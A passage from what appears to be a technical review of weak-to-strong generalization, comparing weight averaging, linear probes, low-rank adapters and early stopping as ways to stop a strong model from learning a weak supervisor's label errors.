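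Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the averaged model was right about many images that both the base and the fine-tuned model got wrong. Suppose an image shows a dog with brown fur standing on grass. One model relies partly on the background and gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other relies partly on fur and gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but their scores average to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so dog scores highest. This happens because the misleading cues favor different wrong answers, while the animal's shape supports dog in both models.

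Their theory gives the size of this effect in a simplified case. Each of two models uses two reliable features and three unreliable ones, and the models share none of them. On unfamiliar data, each unreliable feature takes a random value with probability p. A single model's accuracy is then 1 − p³/9, and averaging the two models' outputs gives an accuracy of 1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729. When p is 0.9, averaging raises accuracy from 91.9% to 97.3%. When the researchers trained two networks on digits with a single misleading colour cue, both learned that cue and averaging them brought little gain.

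If both models get a true-or-false question wrong, they give the same wrong answer, so averaging their weights cannot correct the error, at least with a linear head. Averaging full networks could in principle correct it, but a developer has no reason to count on that.

Confidence also affects the result, because an overconfident model has larger logits and dominates the average. Fine-tuned CLIP was 37% accurate on the hardest shifted set, while its average confidence was above 70%. In the linear example above, if the fine-tuned model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.3, the even mix would give it 0.23 instead of 0.66, and the base model's correct answer would be lost.

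Lin, Tan and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by softening the labels and blending pairs of training images, which raised the even mix's accuracy on the shifted sets from 63.0% to 64.9%. Dividing an ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant worked nearly as well, so most of the improvement seems to have come from lower confidence. Soft weak labels might help in a similar way, because a student that fits a label of 0.7 does not become certain. However, *DisTaC* (2025) reports that softer labels steadily reduced accuracy in a different kind of merging, which combined models trained for eight separate vision tasks.

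### When the labels themselves are wrong

The WiSE-FT results come from models fine-tuned on correct labels and mostly tested on a different kind of image. The fine-tuned model lost some of its skill with sketches because it trained on photographs, but the base model still had that skill. By contrast, a weakly supervised student's test questions may look just like its training questions, but some of its training labels were false.

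Suppose that fine-tuning changes the weights by τ_skill + τ_error, where the first part comes from what the labels got right and the second from the supervisor's mistakes. The averaged model is

θ_0 + (1 − lambda)(τ_skill + τ_error).

Averaging shrinks both parts of the fine-tuning change, the skill and the error, by the same factor. It helps only if the student's answers depend on the two parts differently, so that a smaller change keeps most of the skill but not enough of the error to matter. The table shows the probability each model assigns to the correct answer on three invented questions for a linear head.

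| What the student learned | Base | Fine-tuned | Even mix | Correct when lambda is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.73 | below 0.75 |
| A mistake, with little confidence | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.62 | above 0.33 |
| A mistake, with high confidence | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.27 | above 0.75 |

Any lambda between 0.33 and 0.75 keeps the new knowledge and removes the first mistake, but no lambda keeps that knowledge and removes the second. Whether averaging works therefore depends on how confident the base model was and how confidently the student learned its errors, and both vary by question.

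An even mix was a safe default for correct labels, but it may not be for weak labels. A developer with some correct labels could choose lambda by testing, and evidence from images suggests that this is worthwhile. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) used small sets of labelled, unfamiliar images to choose how to combine a base model with fine-tuned ones. When those images came from the hardest shifted set, accuracy on that set was 35.7%, compared with 32.4% for Model Stock and at most 25.0% for a single fine-tuned model. However, this choice lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

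### Tests on mislabelled images

Nobody appears to have published a test of base interpolation on a student that learned from a weaker model. The closest experiment is in *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), where Mozafari, Wani and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on small images, some with randomly replaced labels, until it fitted nearly every label, right or wrong. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, replacing 40% of the labels cut test accuracy to 76.2%, compared with 98.5% for a model trained only on the correctly labelled images.

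They then measured accuracy at points along the line from the base weights to the fine-tuned weights. At first the model fitted the correctly labelled images and very few of the wrong labels, and test accuracy rose. Farther along, it began to fit the wrong labels and test accuracy fell, so a model partway along the line had higher test accuracy than the fine-tuned model. Mozafari and colleagues suggest using correct validation labels to pick the best point, which requires no retraining if the developer has kept the base weights.

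Random errors are the easiest for weight averaging to remove, because the network has to memorise them one image at a time and does so only after learning the categories. But a student may learn a supervisor's systematic mistakes as early as it learns the task, and then there might be no average of the base and fine-tuned weights that keeps the skill without the error.

Mozafari and colleagues' main method tries to find the direction of the errors and remove only those. It has three steps:

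1. Fine-tune the faulty model a little further on a small set of deliberately mislabelled images, which makes its errors worse.
2. Subtract the earlier weights from the new ones to get an estimate of the error direction.
3. Move the faulty model the opposite way, by an amount chosen without any correct labels.

With CLIP, this recovered an average of 69% of the accuracy lost to mislabelling. Moving the same distance in a random direction recovered almost none of it. The errors and the skill must therefore lie in at least partly different directions, which makes it possible to remove the errors selectively.

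Some of these tests used errors with a pattern. In one, images from certain categories always received the same wrong label. At a noise rate of 40% on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy from 83.1% to 95.5%, compared with 98.4% for a model without the errors. In another, the researchers whitened a patch in the corner of some images and gave those images the same label, and the method almost eliminated the model's response to the patch. These results are more encouraging for weak supervision than the ones with random errors, though a white patch is much easier to distinguish from the real task than a plausible misconception.

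The quality of the pretrained model also mattered. Networks that started from random weights regained only 35% of their lost accuracy on average. Mozafari and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining also improved recovery among networks of the same design.

To use this method on a weakly supervised student, a developer would need examples of the supervisor's mistakes, and finding them requires correct labels. Those labels might be more useful for ordinary training. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, the researchers did not know the error pattern, so they used random mislabelling as a stand-in. The method raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, while briefly fine-tuning on the same 1,000 images with correct labels raised it to 71.6%.

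### Running averages

Burns and colleagues did try one form of weight averaging on weakly supervised students, an exponential moving average. At each training step t it updates a running average m of the weights:

m_t = b m_(t−1) + (1 − b) θ_t,

where b is a number just below 1. They saw no improvement over naive fine-tuning, though they did not tune the method carefully.

This result is weak evidence about WiSE-FT, because a running average mostly combines recent versions of the student, which have already learned from the weak labels. The average includes the base weights only if it starts from them and the developer does not correct for that start. Their share after T steps is then b^T. With b at 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 steps but less than 0.01% after 10,000. Wortsman and colleagues found that uncorrected running averages gave the same trade-off as WiSE-FT between accuracy on ImageNet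 and accuracy under distribution shift. Burns and colleagues do not specify which kind of average they used.

### Language models and preference training

Averaging has helped preserve variety in language models' answers. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on correct solutions to maths problems. With more training, the models solved more problems on the first attempt but became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. For example, a model that solves each of two problems half the time has a 94% chance of solving each within four attempts. A model that always solves the first and never the second has the same accuracy on a single attempt, but it still solves only half the problems after four.

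An even average of the latest model and a version from early in fine-tuning improved both measures. Stopping early or sampling more randomly improved one but worsened the other. On a set of competition problems, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better than the final fine-tuned model when each could choose among many attempts. The anchor was an early fine-tuned version rather than the base model, and the solutions were correct. The study therefore shows that averaging can reduce overconfidence in language models, but it did not test whether averaging removes false beliefs.

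Preference training is closer to weak supervision, since the reward reflects human judgements that may be mistaken. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) examined the abilities that a three-billion-parameter language model lost during such training. Averaging the weights from before and after training gave the best trade-off between reward and forgetting among a wide range of methods. The trade-off differed between layers, so the paper's own method gives each group of layers a separate lambda. However, a model that had learned the reward's mistakes would also get a higher reward.

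WARP (Ramé et al., 2024) averages weights at three points in preference training. It anchors the KL penalty to a running average of the student's weights, merges several separately trained students, and then moves the merged model part of the way back toward its starting point. *Rewarded soups* (2023) averages models trained on different rewards, without including the base. This should shrink errors that only one reward encourages, but leave errors common to all the models.

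A developer can also extrapolate beyond the fine-tuned weights by setting lambda below zero. Zheng and colleagues proposed this in 2024 for models that had already received some preference training. If training moved the model in a good direction but stopped too soon, going farther along the same line should improve it with almost no extra computation. However, extrapolation enlarges the learned errors along with the skill. With lambda at −0.25, the probability of the correct answer in the first row of the invented example rises from 0.95 to 0.98, but in the second row it falls from 0.27 to 0.15. Extrapolation therefore suits a student that has learned too little from mostly correct labels, but would worsen one that has copied its supervisor's mistakes.

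## Do linear probes copy fewer supervisor errors than full fine-tuning?

Weight averaging is meant to undo the supervisor's errors after the student has learned them. A developer can instead leave the network unchanged by running each question through the pretrained model once, recording the activations, and training only a linear probe on them. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per layer at each position in the text, so a probe on one layer at one position has about 4,000 parameters to train, while the model's eight billion stay fixed.

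Freezing the features is the strictest way to limit a student's capacity, but a probe does not use the zero-shot prediction and can contradict it on every question. The probe can only take a weighted sum of what pretraining has already computed. Suppose one activation is +1 if a question asks for an animal and −1 if it asks for a plant, and a second activation does the same for the candidate answer. The candidate can be correct only if the two match, but a weighted sum of them classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly. The probe needs another activation that already records the match, whereas fine-tuning could create one.

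A linear probe cannot learn a supervisor's mistake if no weighted sum of the activations expresses it, and the same limit applies to truths.

### Copying less and knowing less

One student can copy fewer supervisor errors than another and still be less accurate. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 300 of 1,000 questions. A probe that repeats 150 of those errors and adds 150 of its own scores 70%. A fine-tuned student that repeats 200 and adds 50 scores 75%. Nobody appears to have published counts of copied and new errors for a probe and a fully fine-tuned student trained on the same weak labels, so the evidence comes mostly from accuracy.

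Burns and colleagues compared linear probes with full fine-tuning on a subset of their language tasks. When trained on correct labels, probes averaged 72% accuracy and fully fine-tuned models averaged 82%. Even a probe that copied no supervisor errors would therefore average ten points below what the model could achieve. The probes used only the final layer's activations, and another layer might have given better results.

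Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on weak labels, then trained a probe on the changed activations with correct labels. The probe reached 78%, closing six points of the ten-point gap, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations. The probe also clearly beat the weakly fine-tuned student's own answers. They connect this to earlier work on misleading cues, in which models trained on biased labels gave biased answers but still represented the intended concept well.

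These results count against freezing the features, because changing them did more good than harm. Weak labels seem to have done much of their damage to how the student turned its features into an answer. But the 78% depends on correct labels in the last step. Burns and colleagues suggest probing the improved features with methods that need only weak labels. An ordinary probe trained on the same weak labels would probably bring back many of the errors.

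### How fine-tuning distorts good features

The main argument for freezing a model's features comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They point out that fine-tuning changes the features only for inputs like those in the training set, and that the final layer, or head, adjusts to the changed features and so becomes less accurate on inputs whose features did not change.

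A small example shows how this happens. Each input has two numbers, x_1 and x_2, and the correct output is their sum. The student computes v(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2), where v is the head. After pretraining, the student already has the right feature, b_1 = b_2 = 1. In every training example, x_2 happens to be zero.

- A probe changes only v. It learns v = 1, which gives the right output for every input.
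- Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b_1 together and stops once their product is 1. With very small steps, that happens at v = 0.79 and b_1 = 1.27. The training examples never move b_2, so the student now multiplies x_2 by 0.79 when it should multiply it by 1.
- Fine-tuning from v = 1, the probe's solution, finds no error to correct and leaves the features alone.

The third case suggests a two-stage remedy of training a probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. Kumar and colleagues prove that in linear networks with perfect pretrained features, fine-tuning from a random head has some error on unfamiliar inputs at every point in training, so stopping early cannot remove it. Neither a probe nor the two-stage method has this error in this setting.

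They tested all three methods on image classifiers trained with correct labels.

| Method | New images of the same kind | Images of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The first column averages six datasets and the second averages ten. The largest difference came when models trained on sketches were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where the probe scored 79.7% and fine-tuning 55.5%. On a set designed as a near copy of the training data, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the probe 82.7%. Using the unfamiliar test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point raised fine-tuning's average to only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probes chosen the same way. On a set of animal photographs, the features moved nearly 20 times less during fine-tuning when a probe was trained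 first.

Most weak-to-strong experiments draw training and test questions from the same source, as in the first column of the table, where fine-tuning beats the probe even with good features. Distortion should matter more when people can label only easy questions and the student has to answer hard ones.

### Wrong labels and the two-stage remedy

Wrong labels might also distort features on familiar inputs. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels*, Ahn, Ko and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four pretrained image models on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, after replacing some labels at random. With 90% of the labels replaced, the models' features for different categories became mixed together. With 10% replaced, the categories separated more clearly than before fine-tuning. They judged both results by eye from two-dimensional plots of ten categories.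 Weak labels on true-or-false tasks are often 20% to 35% wrong, between these two cases, and their errors are not random.

One remedy is to train a linear probe first, with the features frozen so that wrong labels cannot change them. The probe's loss on each label is then used to separate labels that are probably right from those that are probably wrong, and the full model is fine-tuned only on the labels that are probably right.

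Burns and colleagues tried the simpler two-stage method of Kumar and colleagues on weak labels and found no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not tune it carefully. The method may also have had little to improve in their set-up, because their heads started from the weights the pretrained model used to predict the tokens "0" and "1". These heads were probably better aligned with the task than randomly initialized ones.

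Fine-tuning after linear probing has a further problem when labels are wrong. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, approximate how far a short period of fine-tuning moves the features. In their approximation, the movement is proportional to the gap between each label and the model's current prediction. Training a probe first shrinks most of these gaps, so the features move less. The largest remaining gaps are on the labels the probe could not fit. These are hard cases worth learning if the labels are correct, but labels from a weak supervisor also include errors that the frozen features prevented the probe from fitting, and fine-tuning learns those errors first.

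Tomihari and Sato also found that the head's weights grow much more during probing than during fine-tuning. With a larger head, a smaller change in the features is enough to change the output, so fine-tuning changes the features even less. But a larger head can also make the model's probabilities too extreme, so a developer should recalibrate them before mixing them with an anchor's predictions.

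### Probes trained on weak labels

EleutherAI trained two probes on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, using labels from the half-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was a linear probe, fitted by logistic regression. The other was a nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts each answer by averaging Qwen's labels for the 50 training questions with the most similar activations.

Both probes mostly did worse than the usual weak-to-strong student, with extremely low PGRs on some datasets, though they occasionally beat it on others. Probing other layers or changing the amount of regularisation gave no clear improvement. The usual student trained only low-rank adapters, with early stopping and the auxiliary confidence loss, so the experiment did not compare probes with full fine-tuning. It shows that freezing the whole pretrained model was worse than restricting changes to it moderately.

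Averaging labels over examples with similar activations removes random errors if those examples have the same correct label. But two questions about the lungs may have similar activations even though the candidate answer to one is true and the candidate answer to the other is false. Averaging their labels then removes the information that distinguishes the true answer from the false one.

EleutherAI also used the probes to clean the training data. In one version, they dropped the labels that differed most from a probe's predictions, usually 10% of them. In another, they replaced all the weak labels with the probe's predictions. Overall, the student did worse than with the original labels. This kind of filtering suits random errors, because a probe cannot predict them and its predictions will differ from the wrong labels. If a probe has learned a supervisor's systematic mistakes, its predictions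 will match those wrong labels, and the filter may remove correct ones.

### Errors that a probe can read

The clearest evidence on what a probe copies comes from the SciQ experiment by Burns and colleagues, described earlier. A linear student barely beat a supervisor that used some of the student's features, but it easily overcame random errors. The student learned from 13,000 hard labels, and it could reproduce its supervisor by giving zero weight to the activations that the supervisor did not use.

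The student agreed with the supervisor on test questions much more often than the supervisor was right. Its agreement was still below 100%, probably because it had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student reached roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, removing the random errors but keeping the supervisor's own.

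Fitting a probe by least squares reduces random label errors but not errors that the probe can represent exactly. Random noise with variance σ² in n labels adds about σ²d/n to the squared error of a probe with d weights. With 1,000 weights and 13,000 labels, that is one-thirteenth of the noise variance, and more labels reduce it further. More labels don't reduce a mistake that is a weighted sum of the activations, because the best fit to the labels includes it in full.

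### The gain is at least the disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a theorem for tasks with numerical answers. Let g be the true function, and let d(a, b) be the average squared difference between two functions' outputs. The trained student f then satisfies

d(f, g) ≤ d(f_w, g) − d(f, f_w).

If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the student differs from the supervisor by 0.16, the student's error is at most 0.09. Like the similar guarantee for reverse KL divergence, this one requires the possible students to form a convex set that contains the truth, a condition Charikar and colleagues call realisability when it refers to containing the truth. A set is convex if it includes every weighted average of its members, as the set of linear heads on frozen features does. Training must also find the member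 closest to the supervisor over all questions, not just a finite sample. The supervisor can be any function.

The theorem can be pictured geometrically. Treat every function as a point in space, and suppose the student's possible functions form a flat sheet that contains the truth but not the supervisor. Training picks the point on the sheet closest to the supervisor, so the supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle with a right angle at the student. By Pythagoras, the supervisor's squared distance from the truth equals the student's squared distance from the truth plus the squared distance between student and supervisor. That last term is the student's gain over the supervisor. If the student's possible functions instead form a curved or bounded convex set, the angle at the student can be wider than a right angle, which makes the gain larger.

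The proof needs only one step beyond the picture. Move the student a fraction t of the way toward the truth. Convexity keeps it inside the set, so it cannot get closer to the supervisor than the trained student already is. Its squared distance from the supervisor is

d(f, f_w) + 2t E[(g − f)(f − f_w)] + t² d(f, g),

where E is the average over questions. For very small t this can avoid falling below d(f, f_w) only if the middle average is zero or positive. Setting t to 1 turns the expression into d(g, f_w), which is therefore at least d(f, f_w) + d(f, g).

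The geometry also explains the SciQ results. Suppose the supervisor's error has a part of length 0.3 along the sheet and a part of length 0.4 perpendicular to it, for a total squared error of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Training removes the perpendicular part, but the student copies the rest in full, so its squared error is 0.09. If the supervisor uses a subset of the student's activations, its error has no perpendicular part, and the student does no better than the supervisor. Random errors are almost entirely perpendicular when there are many labels and few activations, so training removes nearly all of them.

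Realisability is the condition most likely to fail. Suppose the truth rises 0.5 above the sheet and the supervisor, with the same errors as before, rises 0.9. The student stays on the sheet, so its squared error is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, compared with the supervisor's 0.25. Its squared disagreement with the supervisor grows to 0.81 because it has also discarded a correct part of the supervisor's predictions. The gap between 72% and 82% in the language experiments suggests that this is common, since a probe could not reach the best answers even with correct labels.

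Freezing the features therefore blocks an error only if no weighted sum of the activations can express it, and it blocks correct knowledge under the same condition. A developer with a few hundred correct labels can measure both effects by training a probe and a fine-tuned student on the same weak labels, then testing them on new questions. On questions the supervisor gets wrong, the developer counts how often each student gives the supervisor's answer. The same count on questions the supervisor gets right shows how much knowledge the probe has lost.

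Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem by training linear heads on frozen features to predict properties of molecules, such as solubility, and found that the students' gain over their supervisors was close to their disagreement with them. They also proposed choosing the student with the lowest value of its supervisor's error minus its disagreement with that supervisor. This rule picked the best of eight students on two of three datasets, and on the third it picked one with an error of 5.0 when the best had 3.8. On one dataset, several of the calculated upper limits on a squared error were negative, which is impossible if the theorem's conditions hold. The rule also requires the supervisor's true error, and a developer with the labels to measure that could test the students directly.

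When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models in a simulation, so that the one with better features did the labelling, disagreement matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor, instead of how much better. A large disagreement therefore indicates improvement only if the student has the better features. A larger network does not always have better features. With little pretraining data, the larger network in the simulation learned worse features than the smaller one, so their roles as stronger and weaker model were again reversed.

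True-or-false tasks usually use cross-entropy loss, which the original theorem does not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, again for a convex set of students. Full fine-tuning does not meet that condition, because one network generally cannot produce the average of the outputs of two networks of the same size. For such cases, the paper gives a similar bound for weighted combinations of k strong models, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

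### What changing the features adds

Although fine-tuning updates many more parameters than a linear probe, it may still depend on knowledge that a linear probe can read. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) examines models that learn new relations, made by taking relations they knew from pretraining and randomly mapping the answers to new labels. The models generalised better to unseen subjects when a linear probe could read the original answers before fine-tuning. Whether the probe could read those answers predicted success better than whether the model could recall them. The fine-tuned models' wrong answers also tended to match the probe's. If the same holds under weak supervision, a fine-tuned student will probably also learn the errors that a probe learns easily.

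Changing the features can also help a student correct its labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a two-layer network that learns from a linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can make it worse. The student has no pretraining, so this benefit comes from learning features rather than from prior knowledge of the task.

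A simulation by Awano and Suzuki shows how feature learning helps when pretraining has found only a subspace containing the right direction. The student has separate neurons for two tasks. The first task's subspace has 128 dimensions, so a neuron pointing at random within it typically has a correlation of only about 0.09 with the right direction. A frozen student would have to build its answer from such neurons. After 10,000 steps of training on a weak model's outputs, the neurons that started out best placed reached a correlation of about 0.95.

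The weak training did not damage the student's skill at a second, related task, whose neurons kept a correlation of about 1.0 with their own direction. For comparison, Awano and Suzuki fine-tuned the same student on labels from the true function. After 20 million steps, the second task's neurons had drifted to a correlation of about 0.8 with the first task's direction, before the first task's own neurons had finished learning it.

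The weakly supervised student drew 90% of its inputs from the first task's subspace, so its training hardly changed the other neurons, and it learned from a transformed version of the weak outputs. The student trained on correct labels saw inputs from every direction. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show that weak labels change features less than correct ones do. The choice of training questions may, however, protect pretrained features without freezing them. Awano and Suzuki also prove that, under suitable conditions, this kind of training preserves the student's features for other tasks.

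Their analysis leaves out the output weights, which decide how much each neuron contributes to the answer. They expect that fitting those weights to the weak labels by ridge regression would push the second task's weights to zero, because the supervisor's outputs contain no information about that task. The student would then keep the features but stop using them. They suggest that penalising changes in the output weights from their starting values might prevent this, and compare this to the KL penalty in language-model training.

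## Do low-rank adapters and early stopping limit what errors are learned?

A linear probe leaves the student's features frozen, while full fine-tuning can change all of them. Two common methods, low-rank adapters and early stopping, fall in between. Low-rank adapters let every layer change, but only in a few directions, and early stopping ends training before the student has changed much. Both rely on the task being easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes.

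LoRA, the most popular low-rank adapter, replaces a d × k weight matrix W with

W + BA,

where B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and training changes only A and B. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. B starts at zero, so the student begins with exactly the pretrained model's predictions. If the task rule needs only one or two directions and the supervisor's quirks need many, a low-rank student could learn the rule and have no room left for the quirks.

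### Ten thousand labels fit in a rank-1 adapter

A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3 8B could store far more information than 10,000 true-or-false labels contain. The model has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each. The adapter needs d + k parameters for each d × k matrix, which comes to 81,920 per layer and about 2.6 million in total. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. At that rate the adapter could hold about five million bits, while the labels contain at most 10,000. Soft labels at eight bits each would still take up less than 2% of the adapter's capacity.

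The supervisor's mistakes take even less capacity to store. If 35% of the labels were wrong at random, a student that already produced every right answer would need about 9,300 bits to record which labels were wrong. Mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as marking longer answers correct, take far fewer. The figure of two bits per parameter comes from very long training on synthetic data, and a short fine-tuning run would store less. But an adapter that held only a hundredth as much would still have room for every hard label.

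Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, proves that rank can sometimes limit what an adapter learns. A rank-r update to a single d × k matrix cannot produce every possible labelling of more than r(d + k − r) examples. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the limit is 8,191 examples at rank 1 and 16,380 at rank 2. With 10,000 labels, the theorem therefore applies only if the developer adapts one such matrix at rank 1, and Llama 3 8B has 224 matrices to adapt. The theorem also shows only that the update cannot produce some labellings, and these may not include the labels from a small language model.

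Burns and colleagues tried LoRA on weakly supervised students and found no improvement over naive fine-tuning at any rank, though they did not tune the method thoroughly. One possible reason follows from the count above. Another is that rank may make little difference in short runs. Thinking Machines found that, with the usual scaling of BA by 1/r, adapters of different ranks have the same learning curve at the start of training and diverge later, when the smaller adapters run short of capacity.

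### What a lower rank gives up

Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models using LoRA adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning when the adapters covered all the layers and the data did not exceed their capacity. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even rank 1 was enough. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each gives at most 320,000 bits of right-or-wrong feedback, far less than a rank-1 adapter can store. If a weak supervisor gave the rewards instead, the adapter would have room to learn the supervisor's mistakes too.

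Harder tasks with more data need a higher rank. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 110,000 programming questions and answers. The model solved 36% of test problems at rank 16, 42% at rank 64 and 50% at rank 256, which matched full fine-tuning. When they continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the model reached 22% at rank 256, compared with 26% for full fine-tuning. In that experiment, full fine-tuning changed the weight matrices in ways that LoRA would need 10 to 100 times its usual rank to reproduce. A low rank can therefore keep a student from learning a demanding skill while still letting it learn a supervisor's simple mistakes.

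LoRA protected what the model already knew. After training on the programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41% on tests of common sense and school science, while the rank-64 LoRA model averaged 51%. Higher-rank models generally forgot more. On maths data, the rank-256 model forgot nearly as much as the fully fine-tuned one, and full fine-tuning gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting on the maths questions and answers.

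LoRA's protection against forgetting also depends on other training choices. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, but it can forget more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA still forgets a good deal. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model reduced forgetting by roughly four percentage points, but stronger penalties made the model learn less or take longer to learn.

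Biderman and colleagues' experiments suggest why weight decay and dropout did not help Burns and colleagues' students. In those experiments, models trained with either method learned and forgot roughly as much as with ordinary full fine-tuning, so the methods barely restrained them at the strengths tested. Weight decay in full fine-tuning also pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward their pretrained values. In LoRA, decaying A and B shrinks the update BA, which pulls the student back toward the base model.

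Weight penalties may help more when the teacher has overfitted its own training data. Moniri and Hassani prove that, in ridge regression, a student can compensate for a teacher's too-small penalty and end up with a lower error than the teacher.

### Adapters resist random errors better than patterned ones

In *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on deliberately mislabelled data. They trained BERT, a small language model, to sort sentences into five levels of sentiment. In some runs they changed labels at random, and in others the errors depended on the wording of the sentence. The table gives the best test accuracy during training and the average test accuracy over the last few epochs (passes through the data).

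| Wrong labels | Full fine-tuning, best | Full fine-tuning, late | LoRA, best | LoRA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, random | 50.6% | 42.9% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| 60%, random | 47.9% | 35.5% | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| 40%, dependent on the sentence | 49.0% | 43.9% | 49.1% | 46.9% |
| 60%, dependent on the sentence | 44.8% | 38.9% | 44.2% | 39.8% |

LoRA and full fine-tuning reached almost the same best accuracy. LoRA's advantage came late in training, when the fully fine-tuned model had begun to memorise wrong labels. A developer who knew when to stop training would have done about as well with full fine-tuning.

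With 60% of labels wrong, LoRA's advantage late in training was 10.6 points for random errors but only 0.9 for errors that depended on the sentence. A weak supervisor's mistakes also depend on the question, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to weak-to-strong training. LoRA fitted the correctly labelled sentences much less closely when wrong labels were present, which suggests that fitting the wrong labels leaves less of the adapter's limited capacity for the correct ones.

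Steele found a similar pattern when news articles were randomly given wrong topic labels. Adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not memorise all the wrong labels, while those of rank 32 and 64 memorised nearly all of them, even when 40% of labels were wrong. With 30% wrong, a rank of about 8 gave the best results. These adapters covered only two kinds of matrix in a small model, so they had far less capacity than the Llama adapter above.

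Steele's theory recommends a lower rank for noisier labels, but the effect is small. The best rank is proportional to

(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1)),

where n is the number of examples, η is the share of wrong labels and α describes how well a low-rank update can approximate the task. Steele puts α between 1 and 2 for typical tasks. Going from no wrong labels to 40% wrong then lowers the best rank by only 7% to 11%.

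Steele also used the difference between ranks to find wrong labels. A rank-16 adapter can memorise a random error that a rank-4 adapter cannot, so a label is suspect if the larger adapter fits it much better. On the news articles, this method found 91% of the wrong labels, and 91% of the labels it flagged were wrong, but the resulting classifier was no more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way. A systematic mistake would be harder to find because both adapters could learn it.

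### Early stopping as a moving mixture

Stopping early keeps the student near its starting weights without adding a penalty. For a model that is linear in its features and trained on squared error, the effect has a simple formula. Training moves the student's predictions from f_0 toward the weak labels f_w at a different speed for each pattern in the data. If the student learns a pattern at speed s, then after training for time t its prediction for that pattern is

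f = e^(−st) f_0 + (1 − e^(−st)) f_w.

After training for time t, the student's output is an arithmetic mixture of the anchor and the label, where the anchor's share is lambda = e^(−st) and s is the speed of learning. Suppose the student learns the task rule at speed 1 and one of the supervisor's quirks at speed 0.01. At time 10, it has learned over 99.99% of the rule and about 10% of the quirk. By time 500, it has learned over 99% of the quirk. Early stopping can't separate the two if the student learns them at the same speed.

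Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyze early stopping in two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer. The teacher has learned the task as well as its limited size allows. The student is infinitely wide and initially predicts zero. If the student trains indefinitely, it reproduces the teacher, mistakes included. If it stops at the right time on a suitable task, its error is on the order of the teacher's error squared, which is the best any stopping time can achieve. For example, with the variation in the correct outputs scaled to 1, a teacher error of 0.01 could become a student error of around 0.0001, ignoring constants.

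This student has no pretrained knowledge, so its anchor contains no information about the task. It gains only by learning the task before it learns the teacher's errors. Early stopping can therefore help even when the pretrained predictions are useless, but in that case it cannot add information missing from the teacher's labels. Oliveira and Paquette show that if part of the task is too complex for the teacher to represent, the student may improve on the teacher by no more than a constant factor.

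The best time to stop also depends on the task. If the correct answers combine a large, simple pattern with a small, complex one, the student may already be copying the teacher's errors on the simple pattern by the time it learns the complex one. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, this conflict means the student's error can shrink only to the teacher's error raised to the power 5/3, instead of 2.

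Their student trains on an unlimited supply of questions, so early stopping is essential. Oh and colleagues show that a student with a finite training set can sometimes beat its teacher without stopping early.

### The best stopping point requires correct labels

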